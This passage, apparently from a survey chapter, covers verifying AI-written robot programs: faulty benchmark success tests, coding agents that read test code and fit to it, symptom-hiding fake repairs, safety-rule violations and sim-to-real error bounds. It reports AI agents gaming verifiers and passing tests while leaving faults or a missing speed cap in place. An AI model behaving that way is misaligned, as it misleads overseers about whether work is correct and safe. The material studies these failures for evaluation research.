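An accurate simulator is little help if the success test accepts the wrong result. In one RESET task, the robot had to lift a carton onto a box. A test translated loosely from the task's description required only that the carton be on the box. The agent's first program, written without any search, knocked the carton flat and scored 100%. The test derived from the demonstration also required the carton to be upright, and the same program scored 0% on it.

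Researchers have found similar faults in the public benchmarks that many teams use to compare robot controllers. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some methods for speeding up neural controllers appeared to make the robot more successful, even though they only approximate the original computation. Tracing these gains led the team to 22 bugs in seven benchmarks, along with four design weaknesses, such as unrealistic masses. In one task, the robot was supposed to drop a bottle into a bin but instead knocked it off the table, and the bottle rolled into the region that the test checked. In another benchmark, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the test required the stove to be off. In a third, the starting counter and the destination could be the same object, so the task was complete before the robot moved. Correcting the masses in one task moved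 the original controller from 21 percentage points behind a faster version to 5 points ahead.

Such errors survive because benchmark designers usually try out a success test on expert demonstrations, which never reach most of the states that a clumsy or unusual controller produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for errors in those other states. They had a language model read the instruction and test code for each of 142 tasks, predict situations in which the test result would not match the instruction, and build those situations in the simulator. A second model judged the resulting images without seeing the code, and two people confirmed every reported error. The team found 61 distinct defects in 49 of the tasks. Forty of the defects caused failures to be scored as successes, and the other 21 did the reverse.

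A common mistake in the success tests was to check the command sent to the gripper rather than the gripper itself. One test counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the robot still held it 21 cm above, because the controller had just sent the command to open the gripper. Song and colleagues changed the tests to measure physical contact, require exactly what the instruction specified, and count a success only if it lasted for one second. Rescoring existing neural controllers changed up to 9.1% of a controller's results but did not change their overall ranking. Scores on individual tasks changed more, with one controller's score for ringing a bell falling from 95% to 20% because the gripper had often stopped above the bell without touching it.

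Both audits rescored neural controllers, but coding agents develop programs on some of the same benchmarks. Replacing the written test with an AI judge removes one source of error but introduces another. In their survey, Li and colleagues cite a comparison of thirteen vision-language models as judges of robot tasks. The best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, reviewed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that those that were fast and needed few resources were generally less trustworthy. A person's verdict is closest to the intended goal of the task, but no one can watch every run of an automatic search.

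### Why search finds the flaws

A test with a low error rate may be accurate enough for judging one program but not for searching through many. Suppose that one candidate program in 1,000 works, and that the test passes every working program and 1% of the others, so it is right about 99% of the time. Among 100,000 candidates, 100 work and pass, and another 999 pass without working. If a search stops at a passing program, that program has about a 9% chance of working.

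The figures are invented, but the effect is general, and it grows when each round builds on the best program so far. An edit that moves the program closer to exploiting a loophole raises its score, so the search keeps it. Flaws in the simulated physics have the same effect. If simulated objects stick to the fingers slightly too well, careless grasps score as highly as careful ones, and a search that rewards speed will select the careless grasps. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues make their agent practise on a wide range of tasks.

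Agents that can read the success test can exploit it more directly. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, measured the effect of this access on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. One language model wrote code to control the robot, and a second revised a library of skills and notes between batches of runs. In one version, the second model saw the recorded runs and whether each had succeeded. In the other, it also saw the partial scores and the test's source code.

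On 16 tasks whose success tests disagreed with their instructions, letting agents read the test raised their success rate from 27.8% to 51.6%. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the tests to require only what the instructions asked and rescored the same runs. The advantage disappeared, with success rates of 45.0% for agents that had read the original tests and 47.2% for those that had not. On nine tasks whose tests already matched their instructions, reading the test made little difference (80.6% with it and 83.3% without).

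One task involved pressing coloured buttons. The original test required two presses of the blue button between two groups of red presses, a requirement that was not in the instruction. The agent that read the test learned this sequence and passed the test on all 20 layouts, but it passed the rewritten test on none. The reverse also happened. Across ten tasks, agents that had read the rewritten tests scored 65.0% on those and 13.5% on the originals.

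The agents did not need to tamper with anything; they learned to satisfy the rules they could see, and some of those rules may have been sensible requirements that the instructions should have included. Huang and colleagues also wrote the second set of tests themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how they interpreted the instructions. Still, the extra skill did not carry over to ten new tasks. The library learned from success alone raised the number of successful runs from 65 to 80 out of 200, while the library from agents that had read the tests raised it to 71.

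### What held-out layouts and hidden tests prevent

Researchers commonly guard against false successes by testing programs on held-out layouts that the agent never practised on. This works well against programs that fit the practice layouts too closely. A program that passes each layout half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 new ones. Held-out layouts also help during development. When Sun and colleagues let RESET keep edits without testing them on separate layouts, the agent still solved the mug task but remained at 0% on the drawer task after eight rounds.

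However, the held-out layouts usually use the same simulator and success test. If the simulated table is 2 cm too low, it is too low in every layout. Huang and colleagues tested their agents only on layouts that neither version had seen, but the misleading 24-point lead still appeared and disappeared only when they changed the test.

Held-out layouts also become a less reliable test each time a developer uses them to pick the best-scoring version, because they become part of the selection. Sun and colleagues therefore kept 50 further layouts sealed until development had ended. Public benchmarks rarely have a sealed set like this. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, list gradual overfitting to fixed tests among four threats to such benchmarks. On LIBERO, a popular benchmark in which each task comes with a written instruction, they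 matched or nearly matched the best published scores with a small model that could not read instructions.

Hiding the success test blocks some shortcuts. RESET's locked test, for example, prevents a program from looking up the verdict and an agent from rewriting a failing condition. But the agent still learns which versions score well, and a search can find a loophole from that alone. The same problem occurs in software development, where coding agents may pass tests by retrieving the original fix, altering the tests or fitting their code to the visible ones, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Blocking the known shortcuts is not enough, because better agents may find others that nobody anticipated.

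Hiding the success test from an agent can also hide a legitimate requirement. The agents that saw only success or failure never discovered the blue-button rule, because failed runs gave no sign of it. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend putting every requirement in the instruction and keeping the test code away from the agent.

An independent check is better at exposing shared errors. A developer can score finished programs with a separately written test, or run them in a different simulator, as Hu and colleagues did. A program that relies on a flaw in the original test or simulator is likely to fail in the second one, unless both have the same flaw. Wan and colleagues also suggest searching for behaviour that a test scores wrongly, before an agent finds it during development.

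### Runs that succeed and still break safety rules

Because most success tests check only the end result, *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety rules to existing simulated benchmarks for neural controllers. The rules cover excessive contact, disturbance of nearby objects, unstable holding and the robot colliding with itself. Fifteen controllers succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs on average, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs were unsafe. Fewer than 10% of runs failed, so more than 8% must have been both successful and unsafe. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

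Coding agents have the same problem. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 32 simulated tasks, each with an obstacle the robot was told not to touch. Without extra safeguards, an agent using GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 50.0% of runs and left the obstacle in place in only 34.4%. Its written reasoning mentioned the obstacle, and repeating the rule in the prompt did not help.

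To address this, the team checked each movement before the robot made it. The agent proposes a route as a series of points, and a separate check rejects any route that would take the gripper or a held object through a box drawn around the obstacle. When the obstacle stands next to the target, the gripper approaches from the far side. Task success rose to 81.2% and obstacle avoidance to 91.9%, so at least 73% of runs achieved both. Xu and colleagues also define a safe success rate, which measures this combination directly.

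A search that selects only for task success will favour the direct route over a longer one around an obstacle if the direct route succeeds more often. Including avoidance in the score can correct this, but a program may also satisfy the safety rule in unintended ways. This benchmark records a collision only if the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, so a gripper that presses hard against a heavy obstacle without shifting it would pass.

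## What reading the program can and cannot reveal

Reading the code does not require a simulator or a success test, so errors in those cannot distort the result. An engineer who compared the button-pressing code with its instruction could have found the unrequested presses of the blue button, regardless of the code's score. But this works only if the fault is visible in the code and the reader notices it.

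### Finding the step that failed

RESET's programs consist of named steps, each with its own entry and exit checks, so an agent can trace a failure to one routine. Step-by-step feedback made a large difference in the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier. The two starting programs, one for passing a mug between two arms and one for opening a drawer, never succeeded. The agent that received reports on each step, along with images, raised both to nearly perfect success rates, while the agent that learned only whether each run had succeeded reached just 12% on the mug task and 0% on the drawer task.

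Both agents could read and edit their code, so readability alone was not enough to fix these programs. A record of the run that pointed to a particular piece of code made the difference. The experiment withheld the step reports and the images together, so it does not show which mattered more. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for ASPIRE, a system that records every perception and control call. This recording and a library of reusable skills together raised success on one simulated benchmark from 14% to 62%.

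An agent can sometimes trace a failure to a single line of code. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code rewrote a simulated arm's controller after each attempt, using images and a log of the run. One fault it diagnosed was a wrong sign on the y-coordinate in the code that converted image positions to 3D positions. But it did not fix every fault it correctly diagnosed. In a stacking task that ended at 91% success, it worked out that the gripper was touching the lower cube but never found a way to place the upper cube without that contact.

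### Repairing a program from a few corrections

Researchers were repairing readable robot programs automatically before coding agents existed. Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018), in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, worked on a soccer robot that switches between simple behaviours such as approaching the ball and kicking it. Slightly simplified, and with the names spelled out, one of their rules for switching is:

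```
if (aim_error < aim_margin and distance < max_dist
        and side_offset < max_dist * sin(view_angle)
        and time > last_kick + kick_timeout):
    return KICK
else:
    return GO_TO_BALL
```

Suppose the robot fails to kick when it should. A person finds that moment in the log and marks it "should have been KICK". The repair tool substitutes the recorded sensor readings into the rule, which leaves a few inequalities with only the adjustable numbers unknown. A constraint solver then looks for the smallest changes to those numbers that satisfy as many of the person's corrections as possible. In the published example, the ball was 40 units to the side, `max_dist` was 80 and the sine was 0.5, so the rule tested whether 40 was less than 40. The solver raised `max_dist` to 80.5.

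The team tuned the robot's program in simulation until it performed well, but on the real field it scored in 24% of 90 trials. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more raised it to 85%. A more elaborate program that the team had tuned for a competition scored in 75%. The corrections came from logs of the real trials, so the higher success rates may partly reflect familiar ball positions.

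The tool needed machine-readable code because it had to extract the inequalities. An expert given the code of three programs and 30 minutes with a simulator was less effective. The expert raised one program from 1% to 65% and another only from 42% to 44%, and left the third at 0%. With two or three corrections each, the tool brought the same programs to 80%, 89% and 100%.

Changing the numbers in a program cannot fix a missing condition. In *Iterative Program Synthesis for Adaptable Social Navigation*, Holtz, Andrews and colleagues (2021) extended the method to add conditions as well. They tested it on a service robot that drove through office corridors but had never learned to wait for a closed door. On the real robot, two versions of the program failed all ten of their trials at the door. After people demonstrated waiting, the tool added the missing logic and both versions succeeded every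 time.

### What the text leaves out

The soccer program that scored in 24% of real trials and the one that scored in 85% had the same structure and differed only in a few numbers. A reader could not tell from the text which was better, because the right values depend on the field. Friction between ball and carpet affects when the robot should stop intercepting and kick, but no variable in the rule represents friction. The rule contains `max_dist = 80`, which suits one carpet but may not suit another, and the published example gives no unit for it.

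Other omissions are easy to see in an invented fragment in the style of recent robot programs:

```
apple = find_object(camera_image, "apple")
target = apple.position + [0, 0, 0.05]
move_hand(target)
```

The first line looks like an ordinary function call, but in a real program it would usually run a neural network. RESET's programs call a pretrained model to outline the objects before each step, and Kuroki and colleagues' programs use a commercial vision model to find the drawer or door. A reader can follow what the program does with the outline but can't predict when a reflection will make the outline wrong. If someone updates the vision model, the robot may behave differently even though the program is unchanged.

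The next line adds 0.05 to the third coordinate, presumably to put the hand 5 cm above the apple. This is correct if positions are in metres and the third axis points up. In many camera coordinate systems, the third axis points away from the lens, so the same line would send the hand 5 cm too far from the camera. Tools can catch some of these errors. The 2021 synthesis tool rejects physically meaningless expressions, such as a distance added to a speed, and *PHYSFRAME* (2021) applies type checking to coordinate frames. But these checks would miss a wrong number in the right unit and frame.

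`move_hand` hides the most from someone reading the program. The whole-body controller that shifted the Unitree G1's base did not appear in RESET's programs. Kuroki and colleagues' commands go through SONIC, whose learned weights are no easier to read than those of any other neural network. Even without a learned layer, the same call can act differently on another machine. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), which examines faults in programs built on a widely used robot software framework, traces three bugs to hardware differences. Such bugs can arise when developers reuse a program without adapting it to the new machine.

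*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) shows how much undocumented numbers can matter. Dan planted one or two faults in a simulated robot's navigation software and asked coding agents to repair it. One fault lowered the heading gain, which sets how hard the robot steers back towards its route, from 2.0 to 0.2. Either value looks plausible in the code. A repair counted as successful if the robot then drove correctly on 21 simulated missions the agent had never seen and passed some further hidden checks.

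On 50 tasks with two faults each, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 49 repairs that passed, but only 17 of them removed both faults. Of the 32 faults left in place, 18 were constants whose correct value the documentation did not state, and none of the 32 causes a failure on its own. Where the documentation gave the correct form of every such fault, the agent removed both faults in 14 of 19 passing repairs, compared with 3 of 30 on the other tasks. The tasks may have differed in other ways too, but the contrast is a good reason to record each constant's unit, coordinate frame and source measurement.

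### How much code a person can review

Verma's racing program has one condition. Kuroki and colleagues counted the `if` and `elif` statements in four programs for simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer and turning on a microwave. The first drafts had 622 in total. After the agent revised them, they had 741, or about 185 each, and average success had risen from 28.3% to 64.2%. The extra conditions may have contributed to the improvement, but they also give a reviewer more to check.

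Each condition normally takes its own line and at least one line of action, so an average program in this set probably has at least 370 lines. The number of routes through the code can grow much faster than its length. Ten separate `if` statements in a row allow up to 1,024 combinations of outcomes, and a program that remembers earlier events may take a different route in every control cycle.

There is no agreed length at which readable code becomes too long to review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's advice that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 usually too large. The Linux kernel limits changes to its stable releases to 100 lines. These figures apply to edits, but someone reviewing a newly synthesized program has to review it all as one large edit. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement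 Learning* (2024) criticizes an earlier method of distilling neural controllers into decision trees because it can produce trees with too many rules to be interpretable.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that reviewers are less effective on larger changes and often pay less attention to the later parts. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, found that reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect when a change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch one in files with more branching, which is evidence against using the number of conditions to measure risk. Having reviewed the same file before also helped, but nobody has that familiarity with a program that an agent has just written. General reviewing experience did not help.

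The limit also depends on what the reader wants to know. If the steps have sensible names, a reader can find the line that sets a grasp height in a 1,000-line program. But to be sure that the program never commands an unsafe speed, the reader has to consider all of it, and the automatic proof tools discussed later are better suited to that.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

The best-known experiments on transparency involve apartment prices rather than robots. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, and some also saw the formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have helped them.

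The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overvalued the apartment. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not, and a repeat of the experiment with 750 new people found the same result. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the visible details had distracted people from the odd input. Participants also did better when they made their own estimate before seeing the formula. A reviewer could likewise write down what the robot should do in an awkward situation before opening the code.

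These participants were members of the public working with a linear formula, and no other team seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Related studies also give reasons for caution. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online predicted an agent's actions more accurately when they had a decision tree, and rated a program as harder to use than a tree or plain text. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) warns that people read too much into what a clear explanation leaves unspecified. Someone reading robot code, for example, might assume that a threshold suits the floor the robot will run on.

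In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to judge the rules valid, which raised their accuracy on valid rules and lowered it on invalid ones. Those who already knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

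Another AI system is often the only recorded reviewer of AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares changes proposed by AI agents and by people in the same software projects. Of the agents' changes that were reviewed, 58% had comments only from AI agents and 8% only from people. For human-written changes, 25% had comments only from people. Some people may have read the code without commenting.

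AI reviewers are good at finding faults that are recognisable from the code alone. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. When correctness depended on knowledge that was not in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function interpolated a rate with the wrong method, and in all five runs Claude raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct. A wrong friction threshold is the same kind of fault, because the code does not contain the knowledge needed to spot it. When AI reviewers correctly rejected a program in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug.

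It is less clear that AI reviews help people find serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional severe ones, and saved no time. None of these code-review studies measured how many faults people catch in an AI-written robot controller.

### Checking the text and running the code

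Automatic checks of program text are fast and consistent, but they can miss large differences in behaviour. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four systems that use language models to program industrial controllers, which repeatedly read their inputs, run their programs and set their outputs. The team gave each system 65 tasks drawn from descriptions of industrial plants and repeated the comparison with seven language models.

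The static score is the share of checks on its text that a program passes, such as whether it calls a required function or contains a required number. For the executed score, the team ran each program with up to six sets of inputs and compared its outputs with those of a correct program.

| System | Programs that compiled | Static score | Executed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
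| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The static scores lie within 10 points of one another, while the best executed score is more than twice the worst. Among the three older systems, the one with the highest static score had the lowest executed score. Part of the gap arises because a program that doesn't compile gets zero for execution but can still pass text checks. Compilation doesn't explain the whole gap, since with one of the language models, AutoPLC compiled more programs than SemaPLC (95.4% against 89.2%) but had a lower executed score (45.7 against 57.4).

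SemaPLC runs its drafts and repairs them. When Tu and colleagues added this stage to a version that already reviewed and compiled its code, the executed score rose from 43.7 to 54.1, while the static score barely changed, from 77.8 to 78.0. The static score comes from text checks that are much cruder than a careful human reader, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an engineer would have done. The executed test is also limited, because the programs ran in a software test environment with forced inputs, not in a plant with real valves and pumps.

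One task shows what each kind of check can find. A controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. Simplified, the code from Agents4PLC worked like this:

```
if sensor_fault: setpoint = 2500
if low_flow:     setpoint = 500
```

If both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first and the setpoint is wrong. Tu and colleagues could find this by reading the code because the requirement specified which condition took priority. An early SemaPLC draft had a different fault, passing the same fixed value to a control block in both cases. The draft compiled, and the fault appeared only when the system forced a low-flow signal and got 2500.

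Predicting how a machine will move is harder than predicting a setpoint. In another of Dan's experiments, four language models had to name the fault in a robot from a list of candidates. They could not see the code, but they had enough measurements to narrow the list to one fault. They were right on 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When Dan also gave them the simulator's output for each candidate fault, they were right on 89 to 94. When the models predicted that output themselves, there was no detectable gain. Even with a clear description of a fault, they needed a simulator to work out its effect on the robot.

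In *RoboBugBench*, Tuzikov (2026) gave three leading models one attempt each at repairing 33 real defects in a robot navigation system. The models repaired between 24% and 36% of them. The success rate was 67% where a repair only had to keep the software from crashing, but 22% where the simulated robot had to behave correctly. Tuzikov also wrote 11 fake repairs that hid the symptom without fixing the defect. All 11 passed the benchmark's driving tests, and a stricter statistical rule rejected only four.

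A person reading those patches might have seen that they only hid the symptom. Reading can also reveal that a rarely needed safeguard is missing. One of Dan's planted faults deleted a speed cap that slows the robot while it turns. When the heading gain is correct, the robot turns quickly enough to pass all 21 missions without the cap, but when the gain is also too low, it swings wide and fails 16 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 restored the gain, passed every test and left the cap out. A reviewer with a list of required safeguards could find that omission before a second fault exposed it.

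## Measuring the gap and allowing for it in the test

An engineer can't tell from the cart's braking program how well the real brakes work. If the difference between simulated and real braking can't be removed from the simulator, the engineer can still measure how large it gets and accept only programs that pass in simulation by more than that amount. This requires defining the distance between two runs and taking enough measurements to put a limit on it.

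### When two runs count as close

Conformance is agreement between the behaviour of a model and that of the real system, within a stated tolerance. Suppose a program starts from the same layout in simulation and on hardware, and let y_sim(t) and y_real(t) be the robot's position in each at time t. One measure of the distance between the two runs is their largest separation at any moment:

d = max |y_sim(t) − y_real(t)|.

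If d is at most ε for every layout and input, the simulator and the robot conform to within ε.

Under this definition, a small delay can count as a large difference. If a real gripper snaps open 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one but otherwise moves identically, the two differ by the full width of the opening during that delay. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore allows a tolerance τ in time as well as ε in value. Every recorded point in one run must have a counterpart in the other that is less than τ earlier or later and differs by less than ε. If the recordings show when the system switches mode, the counterpart must also come after the same number of switches. For a program with named steps, this last condition would catch a run that follows the right path but includes an extra retry.

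Abbas and colleagues test conformance by searching for the starting conditions and inputs that push the two outputs furthest apart. If the outputs differ by more than the tolerance, the systems don't conform, and the engineer has a specific run to debug. If the search finds no such difference, that supports conformance but doesn't prove it.

### Carrying a safety margin over to the robot

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.30 metres from a fixed obstacle, and in simulation it never comes closer than 0.42 metres. Its safety margin, m, is 0.12 metres. If the real robot is never more than ε = 0.05 metres from its simulated position, it stays at least 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37 metres from the obstacle. The real robot keeps the required distance whenever ε is smaller than m.

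With a gap of 0.15 m, the guaranteed clearance is only 0.27 m, so the simulated run does not show that the robot will meet the 0.30 m requirement. The real robot may well meet it, but to guarantee that, the engineer needs a simulator that matches the hardware more closely or a program that keeps at least 0.45 m away in simulation.

A tolerance in time does not reduce the guaranteed clearance here, because a late robot still passes through nearly the same places. But if an obstacle moves at up to 1 m/s and τ is 0.1 seconds, the obstacle may be 0.10 m closer to the robot than at the matching moment in simulation, which reduces the guaranteed clearance from 0.37 m to 0.27 m.

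*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to systems with randomness and to any requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. If the simulated margin is at least c in 95% of runs, and the gap is at most ε in 95% of paired runs, then the real margin is at least c − ε in at least 90% of runs. The engineer has to add the two 5% allowances because the two sets of bad runs may not overlap.

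To estimate ε, an engineer can record the largest separation in each of k paired trials and sort the results. If the trials are independent and run under the same conditions, the next trial's largest separation is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking. With 19 pairs, it has a 95% chance of not exceeding the largest so far. Sun and colleagues ran ten pairs per task, which would give a chance of at most 10/11, or 91%, and only if someone compared the recorded paths as well as the outcomes.

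More pairs allow a less cautious bound. In a test with a simulated car, Qin and colleagues aimed to cover 95% of runs. With 50 pairs, the bound was 0.78 and covered 98.7% of new runs. With 3,000 pairs, it fell to 0.71 and covered 95.2%.

### How small errors grow

Comparing whole runs takes a lot of hardware time, because each run yields one number and every new program needs new runs. Comparing single control steps takes less, since a minute of driving at 20 commands a second provides 1,200 steps. However, the error at the end of a run may be large even if the error in each step is small.

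Let e(k) be the distance between the real and simulated states after k steps. Suppose that each step adds at most γ of new error and multiplies the existing error by at most L. Then

e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + γ.

If the two runs start from the same state, the error after k steps is at most γ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)). With γ = 2 mm, the limit depends heavily on L:

| L | Effect of the closed loop on existing error | Largest possible error after 100 steps |
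|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks it by 10% per step | Just under 2 cm |
| 1 | Leaves it unchanged | 20 cm |
| 1.05 | Magnifies it by 5% per step | About 5.2 m |

A program that steers towards a line and removes a tenth of its deviation in each cycle has an L of 0.9. One that locates an object once and then moves without sensing it again has an L of about 1, so its errors accumulate. L can exceed 1 when a program reacts to delayed readings and overcorrects. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller.

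Conditions in a program complicate the calculation. Verma's racing program switches to a different target engine speed at a set distance from the centre line. Two cars in almost the same position can therefore receive clearly different commands, so no fixed L applies. An engineer can include in γ the largest such jump, or avoid L by running the program in a simulator that adds an error at every step, so that the program sometimes takes each branch.

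### Measuring single steps on hardware

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) added errors to the simulation after measuring how large they should be. They used a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They compared both robots with a simple model that has a position and a heading and takes a forward speed and a turning rate as inputs.

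For each sample, the researchers drove the robot to a random spot, recorded its state and gave it a random command. One model step later, they compared its new state with the model's prediction. A step lasted 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot and 0.1 seconds for the legged one. The robot then kept following the command for a second or more to make the next sample nearly independent of the last.

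The bound is the largest error in N samples. Its reliability follows from the formula for a run of successful trials, where p is now the share of steps whose error exceeds the bound. For the wheeled robot, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198 (in a measure that combines metres and radians). Since 0.995^600 is about 5%, Akella and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of steps sampled in this way stay within the bound. A larger set of 2,400 samples was consistent with this. For the legged robot, 100 samples gave 95% confidence that at least 97% of steps sampled in this way stay within its bound.

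The team then added a random error within the bound to each simulated step and tested navigation controllers on random obstacle courses. They accepted a controller once they had 95% confidence that it would succeed on at least 99% of courses, which takes about 300 runs without a crash. On hardware, with no further tuning, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 randomised runs and the legged robot in all 10.

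The hardware results are good, but the guarantee does not cover a whole run. A simulated course could last 200 steps. If each step had exactly a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound and the errors were independent, all 200 steps would stay within it in only 37% of runs.

Random errors also tend to cancel out, whereas a real robot may always drift the same way. With L = 1, random errors of up to 2 mm in either direction typically add up to about 1 cm after 100 steps, but a constant drift of 2 mm adds up to 20 cm. Simulations with a constant error in each direction would test for such drift.

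Selecting from many controllers weakens the evidence, as it does with held-out layouts. If an engineer tests ten controllers that each fail on slightly more than 1% of courses, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes 300 in a row. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers, but they also ran the final ones on 20,000 simulated courses, which largely removes this concern.

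### Bounds that depend on the state and the command

A single bound has to cover the largest gap between simulation and hardware. In one step, the wheeled robot's commands could move it by at most 7 mm and turn it by about 0.1 radians, yet the bound of 0.198 applied even when it was standing still. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate bound for each state x and command u, so a controller needs extra margin only where the model is inaccurate.

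Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent this function with a neural network. They lay a grid over the states and commands and run one step from each grid point in both a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. They then train the network to output at least the measured difference at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add the grid spacing multiplied by the fastest rate at which the quantities involved can change. The resulting bound covers every state and command and is not probabilistic, but it depends on the rates of change, some of which they estimate from data.

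The test used a wheeled robot in a 3 m square in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The robot hit an obstacle when its controller was designed with the simple model alone, but reached its target when the controller allowed for the gap function. The measured gap was at most about 11 cm in one direction and 8 cm in the other for a step of 0.3 seconds. The published formula adds at least another 17 cm to correct for points between the samples.

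A finer grid reduces the correction but quickly becomes impractical. This robot has two position coordinates and two velocity commands, so halving the spacing requires 16 times as many points. For an arm with seven joints, each with an angle, a speed and a command, it would require about two million times as many.

The method also assumes that the simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored noise. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting position in a noisy version of Gazebo, and it hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

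To account for noise, their new function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the average result of 1,000 repetitions of each step. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an average of N repetitions differs from the true mean by more than δ is at most σ²/(Nδ²), where σ² is the variance of one repetition. A controller designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The team gives a guarantee of 95.95%, though the variances and tolerances in the paper seem to imply a lower figure.

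That percentage is the confidence that the bound holds for the average next state, not the chance that a run avoids a collision. An average path can stay well clear of an obstacle while some runs hit it.

Neither study included a hardware experiment. Both measured the gap between a mathematical model and a simulator, assuming that the simulator resembles reality. A program developed in Gazebo has already run in a simulator, the more detailed of the two, but the gap between the simulator and the physical robot is still unknown. Measuring the noisy version on hardware in the same way would take 441,000 physical steps for every starting state, with 441 commands repeated 1,000 times each.

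### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Sometimes an engineer needs to know how well a program works on average, which requires less data than a bound on every step. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method for this called SureSim. It uses a small number of paired trials to correct the average from a large number of simulated ones:

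estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If a program averages 0.80 in simulation, and the real robot scores 0.05 less than the simulator on the paired trials, the estimated score on hardware is 0.75. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval, which gets wider as the simulator gets worse but stays valid as long as the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest.

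The simulations help only if they predict which real trials will go well. If real and simulated scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only when ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with neural controllers on a Franka arm, using about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The first controller had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the team measured how well it handled other objects. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method saved more than 25% of the hardware trials.

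For a second, more general controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the team left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The simulator predicted that this position would be harder, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the other three. Running more simulations cannot fix this, because the variation in the paired differences limits how narrow the interval can get.

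The calculation uses only scores, so it also applies to program-based controllers. The program must be frozen before the paired trials. If an agent uses those trials to repair the program, the measured correction will be too favourable.

### A statistical check before deployment

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build a statistical test into the development of the controller. They worked with a four-rotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. Their method begins with a small region of starting states in which a linear model predicts that the machine can stay within its limits. It trains a neural controller on a sample of these states, then tests the controller on new random ones.

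If a test run breaks a safety limit or falls short of the required performance, the system adds that run to the training set, improves the controller and restarts the test from zero. Once the controller passes, the system enlarges the region and repeats the process. Passing requires 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A test of fixed length would need 459 successful runs in a row for this.

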